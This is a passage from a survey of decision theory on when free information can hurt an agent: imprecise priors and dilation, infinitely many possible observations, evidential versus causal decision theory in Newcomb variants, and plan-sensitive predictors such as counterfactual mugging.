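0.5 × k/10 + 0.5 × (10 − k)/10 = 0.5

whatever *k* is. All the agent's priors agree on this. But if the agent learns that the marble comes from urn X, the probability of black becomes *k*/10, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The same happens if it learns that the marble comes from urn Y. This is called dilation: whatever the agent observes, its opinion about black becomes less precise.

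The agent can take a bet that pays 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. Without learning the urn, it values the bet at 1. Once it learns the urn, the bet's expected value lies anywhere between −1 and 3. Suppose the agent follows gamma-maximin, a cautious rule under which it chooses the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. It will then decline the bet whichever urn it learns about, and get 0. It can foresee this, so it would pay any amount below 1 not to learn the urn.

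Betting whichever urn comes up has an expected utility of 1 under every prior in the set. It is also the best plan by the cautious rule, because never betting is worth 0 and betting on only one of the urns could be worth as little as −0.5. The agent avoids the evidence because it won't carry out that plan. SIPTA's lecture slides *Conditional Probabilities and the value of information* (2022) give a similar example. An agent accepts a bet with a 25-cent fee instead of watching a coin land and then taking the same bet without the fee, because it knows that after seeing the coin it would pay 50 cents to get out of the bet.

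Good's theorem doesn't apply here, even though it holds for each prior separately. Bradley and Steele explain why by comparing the agent to a committee. Mrs. Black is sure that urn X has all the black marbles, and Mr. White is sure that urn Y does. If Mrs. Black could decide alone, she would want to learn whether the urn is X or Y, then bet if it is X and decline if it is Y, a plan she values at 1.5. Mr. White would want to learn it too, so that he could do the opposite. But neither of them controls what the committee does afterwards. Both know it will decline the bet whichever urn it is, so they agree that it shouldn't find out.

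Bradley and Steele see a conflict among three claims: paying to avoid free evidence is irrational, having a set of priors is not irrational, and every plausible rule for choosing with a set of priors allows such payments. Their solution is a more permissive rule, which excludes an option only if another has higher expected utility according to every prior. Under this rule, the agent may bet or decline after learning the urn, and it can't predict which it will do. By Mrs. Black's prior, learning is worth somewhere between −0.5 and 1.5. That range includes the value of not learning, so the rule permits the agent to learn or not. They prove that this rule never requires an agent to pay to avoid free evidence, though it sometimes allows the agent to do so. They add that, according to earlier work, no rule can do better.

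That is a modest defence of free evidence, since the rule still permits an agent to pay to stay ignorant. Grünwald and Halpern, in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, argue that an agent with a set of priors is sometimes better off ignoring information, even when it is relevant to what the agent wants to predict.

### Infinitely many possible observations

Free information can also hurt an expected-utility maximizer with a single prior if there are infinitely many things it might observe. Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld discussed this problem in 2008. Probabilities are usually countably additive, which means that for any infinite list of mutually incompatible propositions, the probability that one of them is true is the sum of their probabilities. Some theorists, following the statistician Bruno de Finetti, require this only for finite lists. A prior that is only finitely additive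 can be spread evenly over the positive integers, with probability 0 for each integer and 1 for all of them together.

Suppose a fair coin determines how someone selects a positive integer. If it lands heads, the number is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on. If it lands tails, every positive integer is equally likely. Any particular number then has positive probability given heads and zero probability given tails. So whatever the number is, an agent that conditionalizes on it will become certain that the coin landed heads.

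Now let a bet pay 1 on heads and lose 2 on tails. Its expected utility under the prior is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so the agent would decline it. If the agent sees the number first, it will accept whatever the number is, so looking is worth −0.5. The proof of Good's theorem fails because the bet's expected utility no longer equals the sum of the parts that come from each number. For the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, those parts are 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which add up to 0.5. None of them includes the expected loss of 1 on tails. For the same reason, conditionalizing and then maximizing isn't the best plan here. With finitely many possible observations, Good's theorem still holds and this plan is still the best one.

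Kadane and his colleagues raise the same problem for improper priors, whose weights add up to infinity instead of one. Statisticians sometimes use these priors to represent having no information about a quantity. Suppose someone gives equal weight to every pair of positive integers and then learns one member of the pair. Whichever member they see, they will conclude that the other is larger, because only finitely many positive integers are less than or equal to the one they saw and infinitely many are larger.

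### A defect or the price of caution?

These cases can be read as counting against the theories. Bradley and Steele doubt that it could be worth paying to avoid free evidence, since a sensible person could ignore evidence that doesn't help. A bookmaker could also exploit the woman with the Allais preferences. Suppose she would take the risky schedule after looking. In the generous lottery, the bookmaker could offer her a choice between looking for free and paying a dollar not to look. She would pay the dollar and take the safe schedule, which she could have had for free.

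Ahmed and Salow list several replies to the argument about the bookmaker. One is that no bookmaker knows people's preferences this well and can charge them for ignorance. Another is that it is unclear whether the woman wastes her dollar, because she knew she wouldn't take the safe schedule if she looked. A more radical reply is that rationality applies to a person at a particular time, not to a whole life. Her earlier and later selves are then like the players in a prisoner's dilemma, who can each choose rationally and still do worse than they could have done together.

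The other reading is that avoiding information can be an acceptable drawback of caution. Evidence sometimes misleads, and a cautious agent may give that risk more weight than an expected-utility maximizer would. Ahmed and Salow conclude that the appeal of free evidence doesn't provide a neutral defense of independence. Expected utility also has awkward consequences. Ahmed and Salow cite a result by Matthew Rabin about expected-utility maximizers who have diminishing marginal utility for money. If such people would always refuse an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100, they must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any amount, however large.

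Economists have had a similar dispute about ambiguity aversion, a preference for known over unknown probabilities. Galanis reports that Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein object that aversion to information is unappealing in a rational agent. Galanis proves that, for a broad class of preferences, information never has negative value if and only if the agent satisfies one half of dynamic consistency. This half requires that if two acts pay the same when some evidence is false, and the agent would prefer the first after learning that the evidence is true, then it already prefers the first beforehand. Ambiguity-averse agents can violate this requirement and still satisfy a weaker principle, which says that they prefer some mixture of the payoffs they would get with more information and with less to the payoffs they would get with less information alone.

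The advice to ignore unhelpful evidence overlooks that these cautious agents are avoiding a new choice after learning the evidence, rather than the evidence itself. If the woman in the generous lottery could instruct a computer to take the safe schedule whatever her ticket number, learning about the number wouldn't make her worse off. This makes her behavior less strange, but under her theory, both the plan and a later choice that departs from it are still right. Caution doesn't explain the case of the integers, because the agent there values acts by their expected utility. That agent knows beforehand that any number will convince it of heads, which looks more like a fault in the prior.

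### When is a consistent plan also a best plan?

An agent can keep the Allais preferences without being averse to information if it gives up consequentialism. It can then judge its options after a signal by their effect on the whole plan, including what it would have received after other signals. *The ‘Sure-Thing Principle’ and the Optimality of Consistent Plans* (Grant, Roorda and Yang, 2022) studies such agents, and calls a plan consistent if, after each signal, no change to the act prescribed there would improve the whole plan. The best plan is always consistent, but other plans may be consistent too.

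They prove that every consistent plan is a best plan if and only if the agent's preferences satisfy a condition called decomposability. Suppose that replacing act *a* with act *b* only if *e* is true would be no improvement, and that replacing it only if *e* is false would be no improvement either. Decomposability says that replacing it in both cases is then no improvement. The condition first appeared in *Decomposable Choice under Uncertainty* (2000) as a weaker reading of Savage's sure-thing principle. Baccelli and Hartmann point out in *The Sure-Thing Principle* (2023) that Savage introduced the principle only as an informal idea to motivate two of his postulates. One of these, P2, amounts to independence and is strictly stronger than decomposability.

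Grant and colleagues illustrate the difference with an investor who will choose between a wind farm and a nuclear reactor after an election. She ranks her four plans as follows, from best to worst:

1. Build the wind farm whoever wins.
2. Build the reactor if the Republican wins and the wind farm if the Democrat wins.
3. Build the reactor whoever wins.
4. Build the wind farm if the Republican wins and the reactor if the Democrat wins.

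This ranking violates independence, because after a Republican win she prefers whichever project, the wind farm or the reactor, she would build after a Democratic win. Even so, her only consistent plan is the best one, since she can improve any other plan by changing what she does after one of the results. An agent with decomposable preferences that plans this way never expects to lose by looking at the signal, because its plan is at least as good as any that ignores the signal.

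Decomposability also makes planning easier. Savage's shopper could check that one of the 1,024 plans for buying grapes is best by comparing it with only the 15 plans that differ from it in what to do after just one of the possible observations.

Buchak's agents don't always satisfy the condition. Let r(x) = x², and suppose the agent will see a fair coin land and then choose between a sure payoff of 1 and a separate gamble with an even chance of 4.4 or nothing. Always taking the sure payoff is worth 1. Switching to the gamble on heads alone, or on tails alone, lowers the plan's value to 0.775, so the plan of always taking the sure payoff is consistent. Always taking the gamble is worth 1.1, but an agent that started from the sure payoff and considered only one change at a time would never find this better plan.

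## What if acts or observations are linked to the states?

The horse runs equally fast whether or not the agent bets on it, and whether or not the agent listens to the tipster. Good's theorem relies on both assumptions, but either can fail. An act can cause the state, as when the horse's owner hires a better jockey. An act can also be evidence about a state without causing it. And an observation can change the situation, as when Costello lit his match to test it.

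An act's causal influence on the states is not a serious problem by itself, because the states can be redescribed so that the act doesn't affect them. Suppose a win is worth 1 to the owner, and that hiring the better jockey costs 0.1 and raises the chance of a win from 0.4 to 0.6. If the states are "win" and "lose", Savage's formula fails because it uses the same probability of a win for both acts. But the owner can use three states instead: the horse would win with either jockey (probability 0.4), only with the better one (0.2), or with neither (0.4). The choice of jockey doesn't affect which of these is true, so the formula works. Hiring the better jockey is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, and keeping the old one is worth 0.4.

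Good's theorem applies to these states too. An owner who could find out which state was true would hire the better jockey only when doing so made a difference, and would expect 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58. Skyrms points out that an early version of causal decision theory, developed by Robert Stalnaker, Allan Gibbard and William Harper, amounts to Savage's theory with states of this kind, so the theorem applies to it as well.

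### Evidential and causal decision theory

Acts that are only signs of the state are harder to deal with. In the smoking lesion problem, a genetic lesion makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. Suppose that smoking is pleasant and does no harm itself. Deciding to smoke is then bad news, because it suggests that one has the lesion, but abstaining wouldn't remove it.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) weights each payoff by the probability of the state given the act:

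EDT(a) = Σ P(s | a) × u(a, s).

Causal decision theory (CDT) uses states *k* that describe everything relevant outside the agent's influence, and it leaves their probabilities as they are:

CDT(a) = Σ P(k) × u(a, k).

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, expresses the difference with structural equations, each of which computes one variable from its causes. EDT uses the average utility of people who in fact smoke, while CDT uses the average utility people would have if an outside intervention made them smoke. Modeling the intervention means deleting the equation that determines whether a person smokes and keeping the equation for the lesion. If smoking is harmless, a follower of CDT smokes, but a follower of EDT may abstain unless it already knows enough about itself that it would learn nothing new about the lesion from smoking.

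### A free look in Newcomb's problem

The best-known case where the two theories disagree is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box or take both. A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if she predicted the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty if she predicted the agent would take both. Suppose she is right 90 percent of the time, whichever choice people make, and that utility is proportional to money.

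| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty | Value under EDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $900,000 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $101,000 |

A follower of EDT takes one box, because taking one is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000, while taking both is worth 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000. A follower of CDT takes both. If *p* is their present probability that the box is full, taking one box is worth $1,000,000*p* and taking both is worth $1,000,000*p* + $1,000, so taking both is better by $1,000 whatever *p* is.

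Now suppose the agent can look inside the opaque box for free before choosing, and that the predictor is equally reliable about people who look. Whether the agent sees the million or an empty box, it will take both boxes, because that gets it $1,000 more. This holds even for an agent that follows EDT, because once it knows the contents, its choice is no longer evidence about them. Such an agent knows that if it looks, it will take both boxes and the predictor will probably have foreseen this. Looking is therefore worth $101,000 to it, while not looking is worth $900,000. It would pay up to $799,000 to avoid looking, provided that the predictor is just as reliable about people who pay.

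A follower of CDT is indifferent between looking and not looking. It will take both boxes either way, with an expected payoff of 1,000,000*p* + 1,000.

Good's proof fails for EDT because it assumes each piece of evidence has the same probability whether or not the agent looks. Here the box is empty with probability 0.1 if the agent takes one box without looking, and with probability 0.9 if it looks. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz imagines an agent that is almost certain it will decline to look and then take one box. This agent is almost certain that the box is full, so the usual formula gives looking a value of nearly $1,001,000, even though people who look usually get $1,000.

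### Is EDT's refusal a mistake?

In 1981 David Lewis complained that EDT recommends pursuing good news instead of good results, and so "commends the ostrich as rational". Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, find that refusing the free look is easier to excuse than it seems from this description. In their version, the experimenters will reveal what is in the box unless the agent pays $1. An agent who follows EDT pays, because it foresees that it would take both boxes after looking, which it now regards as the worse choice. If it could commit itself to taking one box whatever it saw, it would keep the dollar and look. Like Neth's Ann, it is avoiding a later choice rather than the information itself.

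Isaacs and Levinstein think another case does justify Lewis's charge. A prisoner's captors have tossed a fair coin, and they will torture him if it landed tails. In each of two rounds he sees a light that is red with probability 0.9 if the coin landed tails and 0.1 if it landed heads. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to make the light red in any later round, however the coin landed. The captors erase his memory between rounds, and he is sure he will always decide the same way. He now sees red. If he doesn't pay, he is 90 percent confident he will be tortured. If he pays, he may be in the second round after a green light in the first, and a green and a red light together give no evidence about the coin, so his confidence falls to between 50 and 90 percent. EDT therefore recommends paying, although paying doesn't affect the coin and no later decision depends on it except whether to pay again.

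This is a more serious problem for EDT, but it depends on a disputed view of how the prisoner should reason when he can't tell which round it is. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that on one rival view, paying gives him no reason to be more hopeful. They also report Ahmed's reply that an ostrich-like theory would recommend manipulating one's beliefs directly, such as by taking a pill that makes everything seem fantastic. EDT doesn't recommend that, since knowing one has taken such a pill is not evidence that things are going well.

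Another argument uses the free look to defend taking both boxes in the original problem. *Preference Reflection (EDC, ch.7, part 2)*, a blog post about Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, describes a friend who has seen what is in the opaque box. Whatever she saw, she would advise taking both boxes. The agent already knows this, so it seems the agent should follow her advice without hearing it. This is the sure-thing principle again, and a follower of EDT can reply that the principle is reliable only if the choice is not evidence about the state. The friend compares the two choices with the contents held fixed, but the agent thinks the contents are likely to differ with its choice. The argument is therefore most persuasive to people who already agree with CDT that the contents should be held fixed.

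A more ambitious defense changes how a follower of EDT chooses. According to *Can you control the past?*, an attractive version of EDT may require the agent to follow the policy it would have wanted to commit to if it "forgot" some of what it now knows. Such an agent could safely look, because it would still take one box whatever it saw.

### Do followers of EDT end up richer?

The most popular defense of EDT is that its followers foreseeably do better. With a 90 percent reliable predictor, people who take one box average $900,000 and people who take both average $101,000. Ahmed and Huw Price argued in 2012 that if everyone can see this in advance, taking one box is rational. The same argument supports refusing the free look, since people who refuse it and take one box end up richer than people who look.

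Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, replies with a game in which followers of EDT do worse. A player sees a fair coin land and publicly announces "Up" or "Down". A demon then guesses how the coin landed. The demon hasn't seen the coin, but has predicted the player's strategy almost perfectly. It wants to guess correctly, and guesses at random if the announcement is uninformative or surprising. The table gives the player's payoffs.

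| Coin and announcement | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, Down | 0 | 44 |

After heads, every theory recommends Up. After tails, a player who follows EDT expects the demon to have predicted their choice. If they are the kind of player who always announces Up, the demon guesses at random and they average 34. If they are the kind who announces Down after tails, the demon guesses tails and they get 44. So they announce Down after tails, and over many games they average (40 + 44) / 2 = 42.

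Dmitri Gallow's version of CDT also recommends Up after tails, because Up is better by 12 if the demon predicted Up, while Down is better by only 4 if the demon predicted Down. A player who always announces Up reveals nothing by doing so, and averages (40 + 400 + 40 + 28) / 4 = 127.

Free information also hurts the player in Weatherson's game. If a follower of EDT couldn't see the coin, and the demon knew this, the player would announce Up and expect 127. Seeing the coin reduces this expectation to 42, because the player's announcement will then reveal how the coin landed.

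Weatherson concludes that defenders of EDT can't consistently use average riches as the test, not that Gallow's theory is better. Neither theory's recommendations would change if the payoff of 400 were replaced by any other positive amount, but followers of EDT would average more if that amount were below 60. Ian Wells published an earlier case against the test in 2019, and Ahmed objected that followers of the two theories begin it with different beliefs about their own later choices. Weatherson's players have the same beliefs when the coin lands tails, so this objection doesn't apply to them.

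Part of the trouble is that "doing better" can mean several things. Sjölander proposes measuring a decision theory by how people would fare if an intervention made a whole population follow it. He shows that, under certain assumptions, the best theory by this measure is what he calls personal decision theory, in which agents maximize their own expected counterfactual utility according to their subjective model. Someone who prefers a different measure need not agree that this theory is best.

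### Could Newcomb's problem really happen?

Ahmed has called Newcomb's problem science fiction, but EDT recommends one box even if the predictor is barely better than chance. If she is right with probability *R*, one box is better when

1,000,000*R* > 1,000,000(1 − *R*) + 1,000,

which means when *R* is above 0.5005. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that a predictor could achieve useful accuracy with present-day methods, by examining people and exploiting statistical patterns in who takes one box. He thinks it is clear in such concrete cases that people should take both boxes.

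Neal argues that near-perfect prediction is different because the predictor would have to simulate the person's thoughts. If the simulation is conscious, the person deciding can't tell whether they are the real participant or the simulated one. The simulated choice causes the prediction, so CDT recommends taking one box as well. On this account, the link between choice and prediction is causal, not just evidential, but the argument relies on a functionalist view of consciousness, on which an accurate simulation of a mind would itself be conscious.

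Neal also examines Newcomb insurance, a variant from Ahmed's book with a sequence of decisions. He argues that this variant, unlike the standard problem, requires fantastic technology to set up. If the participants are simulated, CDT's recommendation can become unstable, but he thinks reasonable ways of resolving the instability lead to a sensible decision.

### When can CDT recommend ignorance?

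Skyrms extended Good's theorem to versions of CDT in which an act and a state determine only the chances of various consequences. For each consequence *c*, act *a*, state *k* and piece of evidence *e*, he gives two conditions that are together sufficient:

- u(c, a, k, e) = u(c, a, k)
- P(c | a, k, e) = P(c | a, k)

The first condition is that the information is free, in the sense that learning it doesn't make any consequence better or worse. In Schwarz's example, a reader would enjoy a crime novel more than a biography, but reading a plot summary first would spoil the suspense, which violates this condition. The second condition is that the evidence is relevant only because it indicates which state is true. Given the state, the evidence doesn't change the chance that an act will have a particular consequence. If both conditions hold, the expected utility of an act in a state is the same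 whatever the evidence, so it can replace u(a, s) in Good's proof.

These conditions leave out the possibility that looking is itself a sign of the state. Maher (1990), in *Symptomatic Acts and the Value of Evidence in Causal Decision Theory*, shows that CDT may then recommend against a free observation. In a simple example from Schwarz, an agent can take a black box or a white box, and can first look out of the window to see whether it is raining. If a reliable predictor foresaw that the agent would look, she put $1 in the black box and nothing in the white one. Otherwise she put $2 in the white box and nothing in the black one. The agent thinks the two predictions are equally likely.

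If the agent doesn't look, it will take the white box, which is worth 0.5 × $2 = $1. If it looks, it will become confident that the predictor foresaw this, and will take the black box. But CDT evaluates looking with the agent's present probabilities, by which the black box is worth only 0.5 × $1 = $0.50, so the agent refuses to look. The weather has nothing to do with the boxes. Looking would change the agent's choice of box because the agent would learn that it is someone who looks.

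Maher also shows that CDT never recommends against free observation if the agent can control its future choices. As with Ahmed and Salow's principle, having more plans to choose from can't hurt. In Schwarz's example, an agent that could commit itself to the white box would lose nothing by looking.

Maher finds that without such control, an agent who follows CDT may even take one box in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the agent thinks the opaque box is as likely to be full as empty. After choosing, but before opening any box, it must accept one of two free tickets. One pays $10,000 if the opaque box was full, and the other pays $3,000 if it was empty. The agent will accept the first ticket if it took one box, because it will then be confident that the box was full, and the second if it took both. Given its present probabilities, the first ticket has an expected value of $5,000 and the second $1,500.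 The $3,500 difference outweighs the $1,000 in the transparent box, so the agent takes one box to ensure that it will later accept the first ticket.

One possible repair is to require that an act be ratifiable, meaning that it still seems best supposing the agent performs it. Looking out of the window passes this test because, supposing the agent looks, the dollar is probably in the black box, which is the box the agent will take. Not looking also passes, so the requirement permits either act.

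Schwarz has another example in which looking isn't a symptom of anything. A psychologist has put $1 in whichever of two boxes she thinks the agent would pick if it had no evidence favoring either. Someone else offers the agent a note that says where the dollar is, and the agent is 90 percent confident that the note is right. If the psychologist is reliable, the agent can expect about $1 by picking without reading the note, but if it reads the note, it will follow it and expect only $0.90. Good's proof assumes that choosing without looking is worth the expected value of the best single act. Here each box has an expected value of only $0.50 beforehand, because the agent doesn't know which it will pick, yet picking is worth about $1.

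### Evidence from one's own deliberation

An agent also gets information by deliberating, because it learns which way it is leaning. Richard Jeffrey and Ellery Eells explored whether this could stop EDT from recommending one box. Once the agent knows that it is about to take one box, taking it might provide no further evidence about the contents, so the agent would then prefer to take both. Skyrms objects that EDT may not recommend using this information. If a follower of EDT would refuse to look in the box, it may also refuse to update on its own inclinations, for the same reason.

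For CDT, Good's theorem seems to support using whatever deliberation reveals, but only if deliberation is free. In one of Skyrms's examples, a demon has predicted which of two boxes the agent will take and has put money in the other, $1,000 if that is box A and $1,100 if it is box B. When the agent leans toward one box, it concludes that the money is probably in the other. If the demon is almost perfectly reliable, the two boxes look equally good when the agent is about 52 percent confident that it will take B, and its deliberation can stall there.

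An agent that never decides gets nothing, so the risk of stalling counts against deliberating. Good's theorem compares choosing now with choosing later, and doesn't cover a process that may end without a choice. If the risk of stalling is high enough, CDT can recommend picking a box at once. Skyrms suggests that an agent could also set a time limit, after which it picks at random, weighted by its inclinations, but this wouldn't help if the demon punished randomizing.

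### Information that other people react to

Predictors are rare, but people often react to what others know. The economist Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1971 that such reactions can make public information harmful. Suppose two farmers know that exactly one of their fields, each equally likely, will produce a crop of size 100. Each farmer's utility is the square root of the amount he ends up with. If they agree in advance to share the crop, each gets 50 for certain, a utility of √50 ≈ 7.07. If someone announces which field will produce the crop before they sign, the lucky farmer has no reason to share, so each farmer's expected utility before the announcement is 0.5 × √100 = 5.

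Both farmers would therefore pay to prevent the announcement, though neither would mind it once they had signed. It would also do no harm if they couldn't insure each other, since each would expect 5 either way. The information is harmful because it removes an option, so it isn't free in the sense Good's theorem requires.

One farmer could still gain by secretly finding out which field was the lucky one. He would sign only if it was not his own, for an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 7.07, or about 8.54. But if the other farmer knew that he had looked, she would realize that he would sign only if the crop was going to be hers, and she would refuse, returning both to an expected utility of 5. A single decision-maker can ignore unhelpful information, but this farmer would also have to convince his neighbor that he was ignoring it.

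Hirshleifer asked how much a community of identical people should pay an outsider to tell them all which future state will occur. His answer was nothing. The blog post *social value of homo economicus* (2009) quotes this answer and objects that it contradicts common sense and experience. The common-sense view may come from cases where information helps people produce more. If the announcement also let the lucky farmer grow a larger crop, it could be worth having, but the crop would have to reach 200 just to make up for the lost insurance, since 0.5 × √200 is about 7.07.

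Another kind of inquiry can remain valuable when people's interests conflict. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, study agents that are uncertain about their own values. In their example, an arborist and a baker both want the same rare orange, and any division seems to give one more only by giving the other less. On reflection, the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker the rind. "Divide the orange" covers several acts, and one of them is better for both than the division they had in mind.

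London and Mohseni assume that the value an agent now assigns to an act equals the value the agent expects to assign after refining the act. Suppose dividing the orange is worth 5 to the baker, and she expects reflection to reveal two equally likely versions, worth 3 and 7. Their average is still 5, but she gets 7 if she can choose the version. As in Good's proof, the gain comes from choosing after drawing a distinction instead of before.

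Refining one's values provably has strictly positive expected utility under broad conditions, including some chance that the versions differ in value. When even one player in a two-player zero-sum game refines their values, the game becomes positive-sum in expectation. In Nash bargaining, a standard model of how two parties divide the gains from an agreement, both can expect to benefit. These results don't restore Good's theorem for games, because the players gain by discovering better options, not by learning about the state. A positive sum doesn't guarantee that each player gains, so the bargaining result is more reassuring to someone worried about how the other side will respond.

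## What if a predictor responds to the agent's whole plan?

In the standard version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor responds to the only choice the agent makes. Other predictors respond to what the agent would do after evidence it may never receive. The value of a plan then depends partly on instructions the agent never carries out, and an agent that conditionalizes and then maximizes expected utility may fail to follow the best plan.

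### Why the terms no longer separate

Let P(s | f) be the probability of state *s* given that the agent has plan *f*, and let u(f, s) be the payoff in that state, which may now depend on the whole plan. The prior expected utility of the plan is

V(f) = Σₑ Σ P(s | f) × u(f, s),

where the inner sum runs over the states in *e*. There is still one term for each piece of evidence. In the earlier derivation, however, the term for *e* contained only one of the plan's acts, f(e). Now it may also contain what the plan prescribes for other evidence. If the agent changes one act, several terms can change, so the best act for each piece of evidence taken separately need not add up to the best plan.

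Suppose a sponsor at the racetrack knows the agent's plan. If the tipster forecasts a loss, the sponsor pays the agent 0.5, but only if the agent would have declined the bet after a forecast of a win. Never betting is now worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, while betting only after a forecast of a win is still worth 0.16. But an agent that conditionalizes on a forecast of a win will bet, because the forecast rules out the sponsor's payment and the bet has an expected gain of 0.4.

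### Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent

Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, so the agent sees whether the second box contains the million before it chooses. The predictor has put the million there if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. She is right 90 percent of the time, whatever the agent's plan.

The words "on seeing it full" are necessary. If the predictor tried to predict only whether the agent would take one box, an agent could make her wrong every time by taking one box when the million is missing and both boxes when it is there. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, propose as a general principle that accurate predictions should depend on the agent's decision rule, a function from observations to acts, rather than on the act itself.

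The agent has four plans. The table gives their values in dollars.

| Plan | Chance of a full box | Term for a full box | Term for an empty box | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box if full, both if empty | 0.9 | 900,000 | 100 | 900,100 |
| Always one box | 0.9 | 900,000 | 0 | 900,000 |
| Always both boxes | 0.1 | 100,100 | 900 | 101,000 |
| Both boxes if full, one if empty | 0.1 | 100,100 | 0 | 100,100 |

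Under the first and third plans, the agent takes both boxes if the second box is empty. This adds $100 to the first plan's expected payoff and $900 to the third's, because an empty box is nine times as likely if the agent would take both boxes on seeing the million.

An agent that conditionalizes on what it sees will take both boxes whether it follows EDT or CDT, as with the free look into the opaque box. It therefore expects $101,000, which is $799,100 less than the best plan is worth.

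In the opaque version, followers of EDT end up richer than followers of CDT, but here they do just as badly. MacDermott and colleagues calculate that, with a 99 percent reliable predictor, either kind of agent expects $11,000, but could raise this to $990,010 by binding itself in advance to take only one box if it sees the million. Both kinds would do so if they could.

The problem comes from dividing by P(e). In the proof for the horse race, the division was harmless because P(e) was the same for every act. Here the chance of seeing the million is 0.9 for an agent that would leave the thousand behind and 0.1 for one that would take it. Before looking, the agent compares 0.9 × $1,000,000 with 0.1 × $1,001,000. After looking, it compares $1,000,000 with $1,001,000, without the probabilities that favored taking one box. The first plan beats always taking both boxes as long as the predictor's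 reliability is above about 0.50025.

The same problem can arise between people, without a mysterious predictor. In an example from *Updateless Decision Theory*, Alice threatens to hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her. Once he has stolen something small, carrying out the threat would only leave her worse off. Suppose she loses 10 from the theft and another 20 if she retaliates. Bob is a good judge of character, and steals with probability 0.8 from people who would let it go but only 0.05 from people who would retaliate. The plan to let it go is worth 0.8 × (−10) = −8, and the plan to retaliate is worth 0.05 × (−30) = −1.5. Standard game theory still rules out the plan to retaliate, because it requires every part of a plan to be best when the player would carry it out.

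### Counterfactual mugging

In transparent Newcomb, an agent who leaves the thousand behind gets a million. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes a case in which an agent who gives up money gets nothing in return. Omega, a perfectly honest being that can predict the agent, has tossed a fair coin. If it landed heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid $100 on tails. If it landed tails, Omega asks for the $100. The agent first hears about the arrangement when Omega tells it that the coin landed tails.

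By the prior, a plan to pay is worth

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950,

and a plan to refuse is worth $0. After conditionalizing on tails, though, the agent expects to lose $100 by paying and to gain nothing, so EDT and CDT both recommend refusing. Nesov stipulates that the game will never be repeated, which removes any ordinary reason to build a reputation for paying.

The coin is fair whatever the agent plans, but the payoff after heads depends on what the agent would do after tails. In the plan's expected payoff, paying lowers the term for tails from 0 to −$50 and raises the term for heads from 0 to $5,000. An agent that has conditionalized on tails considers only the loss. As in the other cases, the prediction doesn't have to be very accurate. If Omega is right with probability *R* whichever plan the agent has, paying is the better plan when *R* is above 0.505.

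A reply to *Counterfactual Mugging* adds a second being, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. Suppose the agent will meet No-mega with probability *p* and otherwise play Omega's game. A plan to pay Omega is worth $4,950 × (1 − *p*) and a plan to refuse is worth $10,000 × *p*, so paying is better only if *p* is below about 0.33. Paying is still the better plan for an agent that thinks a being like No-mega is far less likely than Omega. But the best plan now depends on how likely the agent thought each being that might respond to its plan was, before it met any of them. An agent that updates could disregard No-mega after meeting Omega, but the value of a plan depends on the prior probabilities.

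### When does updating still lead to the best plan?

An agent that conditionalizes and follows EDT can still attain the best plan when a predictor responds to its plan. It will do so if two conditions hold. First, for every piece of evidence *e* and every state *s* in *e*, P(s | f) and u(f, s) depend on the plan *f* only through f(e), the act it prescribes for *e*. Second, the agent can combine any acts into a plan.

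First, the terms separate again. Each one depends only on f(e), so we can write it as G(f(e), e), and

V(f) = Σₑ G(f(e), e).

The agent can maximize this sum by maximizing each term.

Second, the probability of each piece of evidence is the same for every plan. P(e | f) is the sum of P(s | f) over the states in *e*, so it can depend only on f(e). If the agent changes only its act for *e*, the probabilities of all the other pieces of evidence stay the same. The probabilities always sum to 1, so the probability of *e* must stay the same too.

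Third, once the agent has learned *e*, EDT values an act *a* at G(a, e) / P(e). P(e) is the same for every act, so the agent performs an act that maximizes G(a, e), the term for *e*. The agent does this whatever evidence arrives, so together these acts form a best plan.

The standard Newcomb problem satisfies the condition trivially, because the agent learns nothing relevant before choosing. There is only one piece of evidence, with probability 1, so a plan is the same thing as an act. EDT recommends taking one box, which is the best plan and is worth $900,000. The result doesn't extend to CDT, which recommends taking both boxes because it holds the probability of a full box fixed. The condition allows the states within *e* to depend on f(e), but CDT ignores this dependence unless it is causal.

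The condition can also hold when the agent receives real evidence. Suppose a coin toss determines whether a lamp shows red or green, and the agent sees the lamp before choosing whether to take only the opaque box or both boxes. The predictor knows which color the lamp will show, and fills the opaque box according to what she expects the agent to do on seeing that color. Each color has probability 0.5 under every plan, and when the lamp is red, the contents of the box depend only on the plan for red. An agent that conditionalizes and follows EDT takes one box after either color, as the best plan prescribes. The condition would fail if, when the lamp was red, the predictor instead filled the box according to the plan for green. After seeing red, the agent would then get no evidence about the box from its choice unless it thought its two choices were connected.

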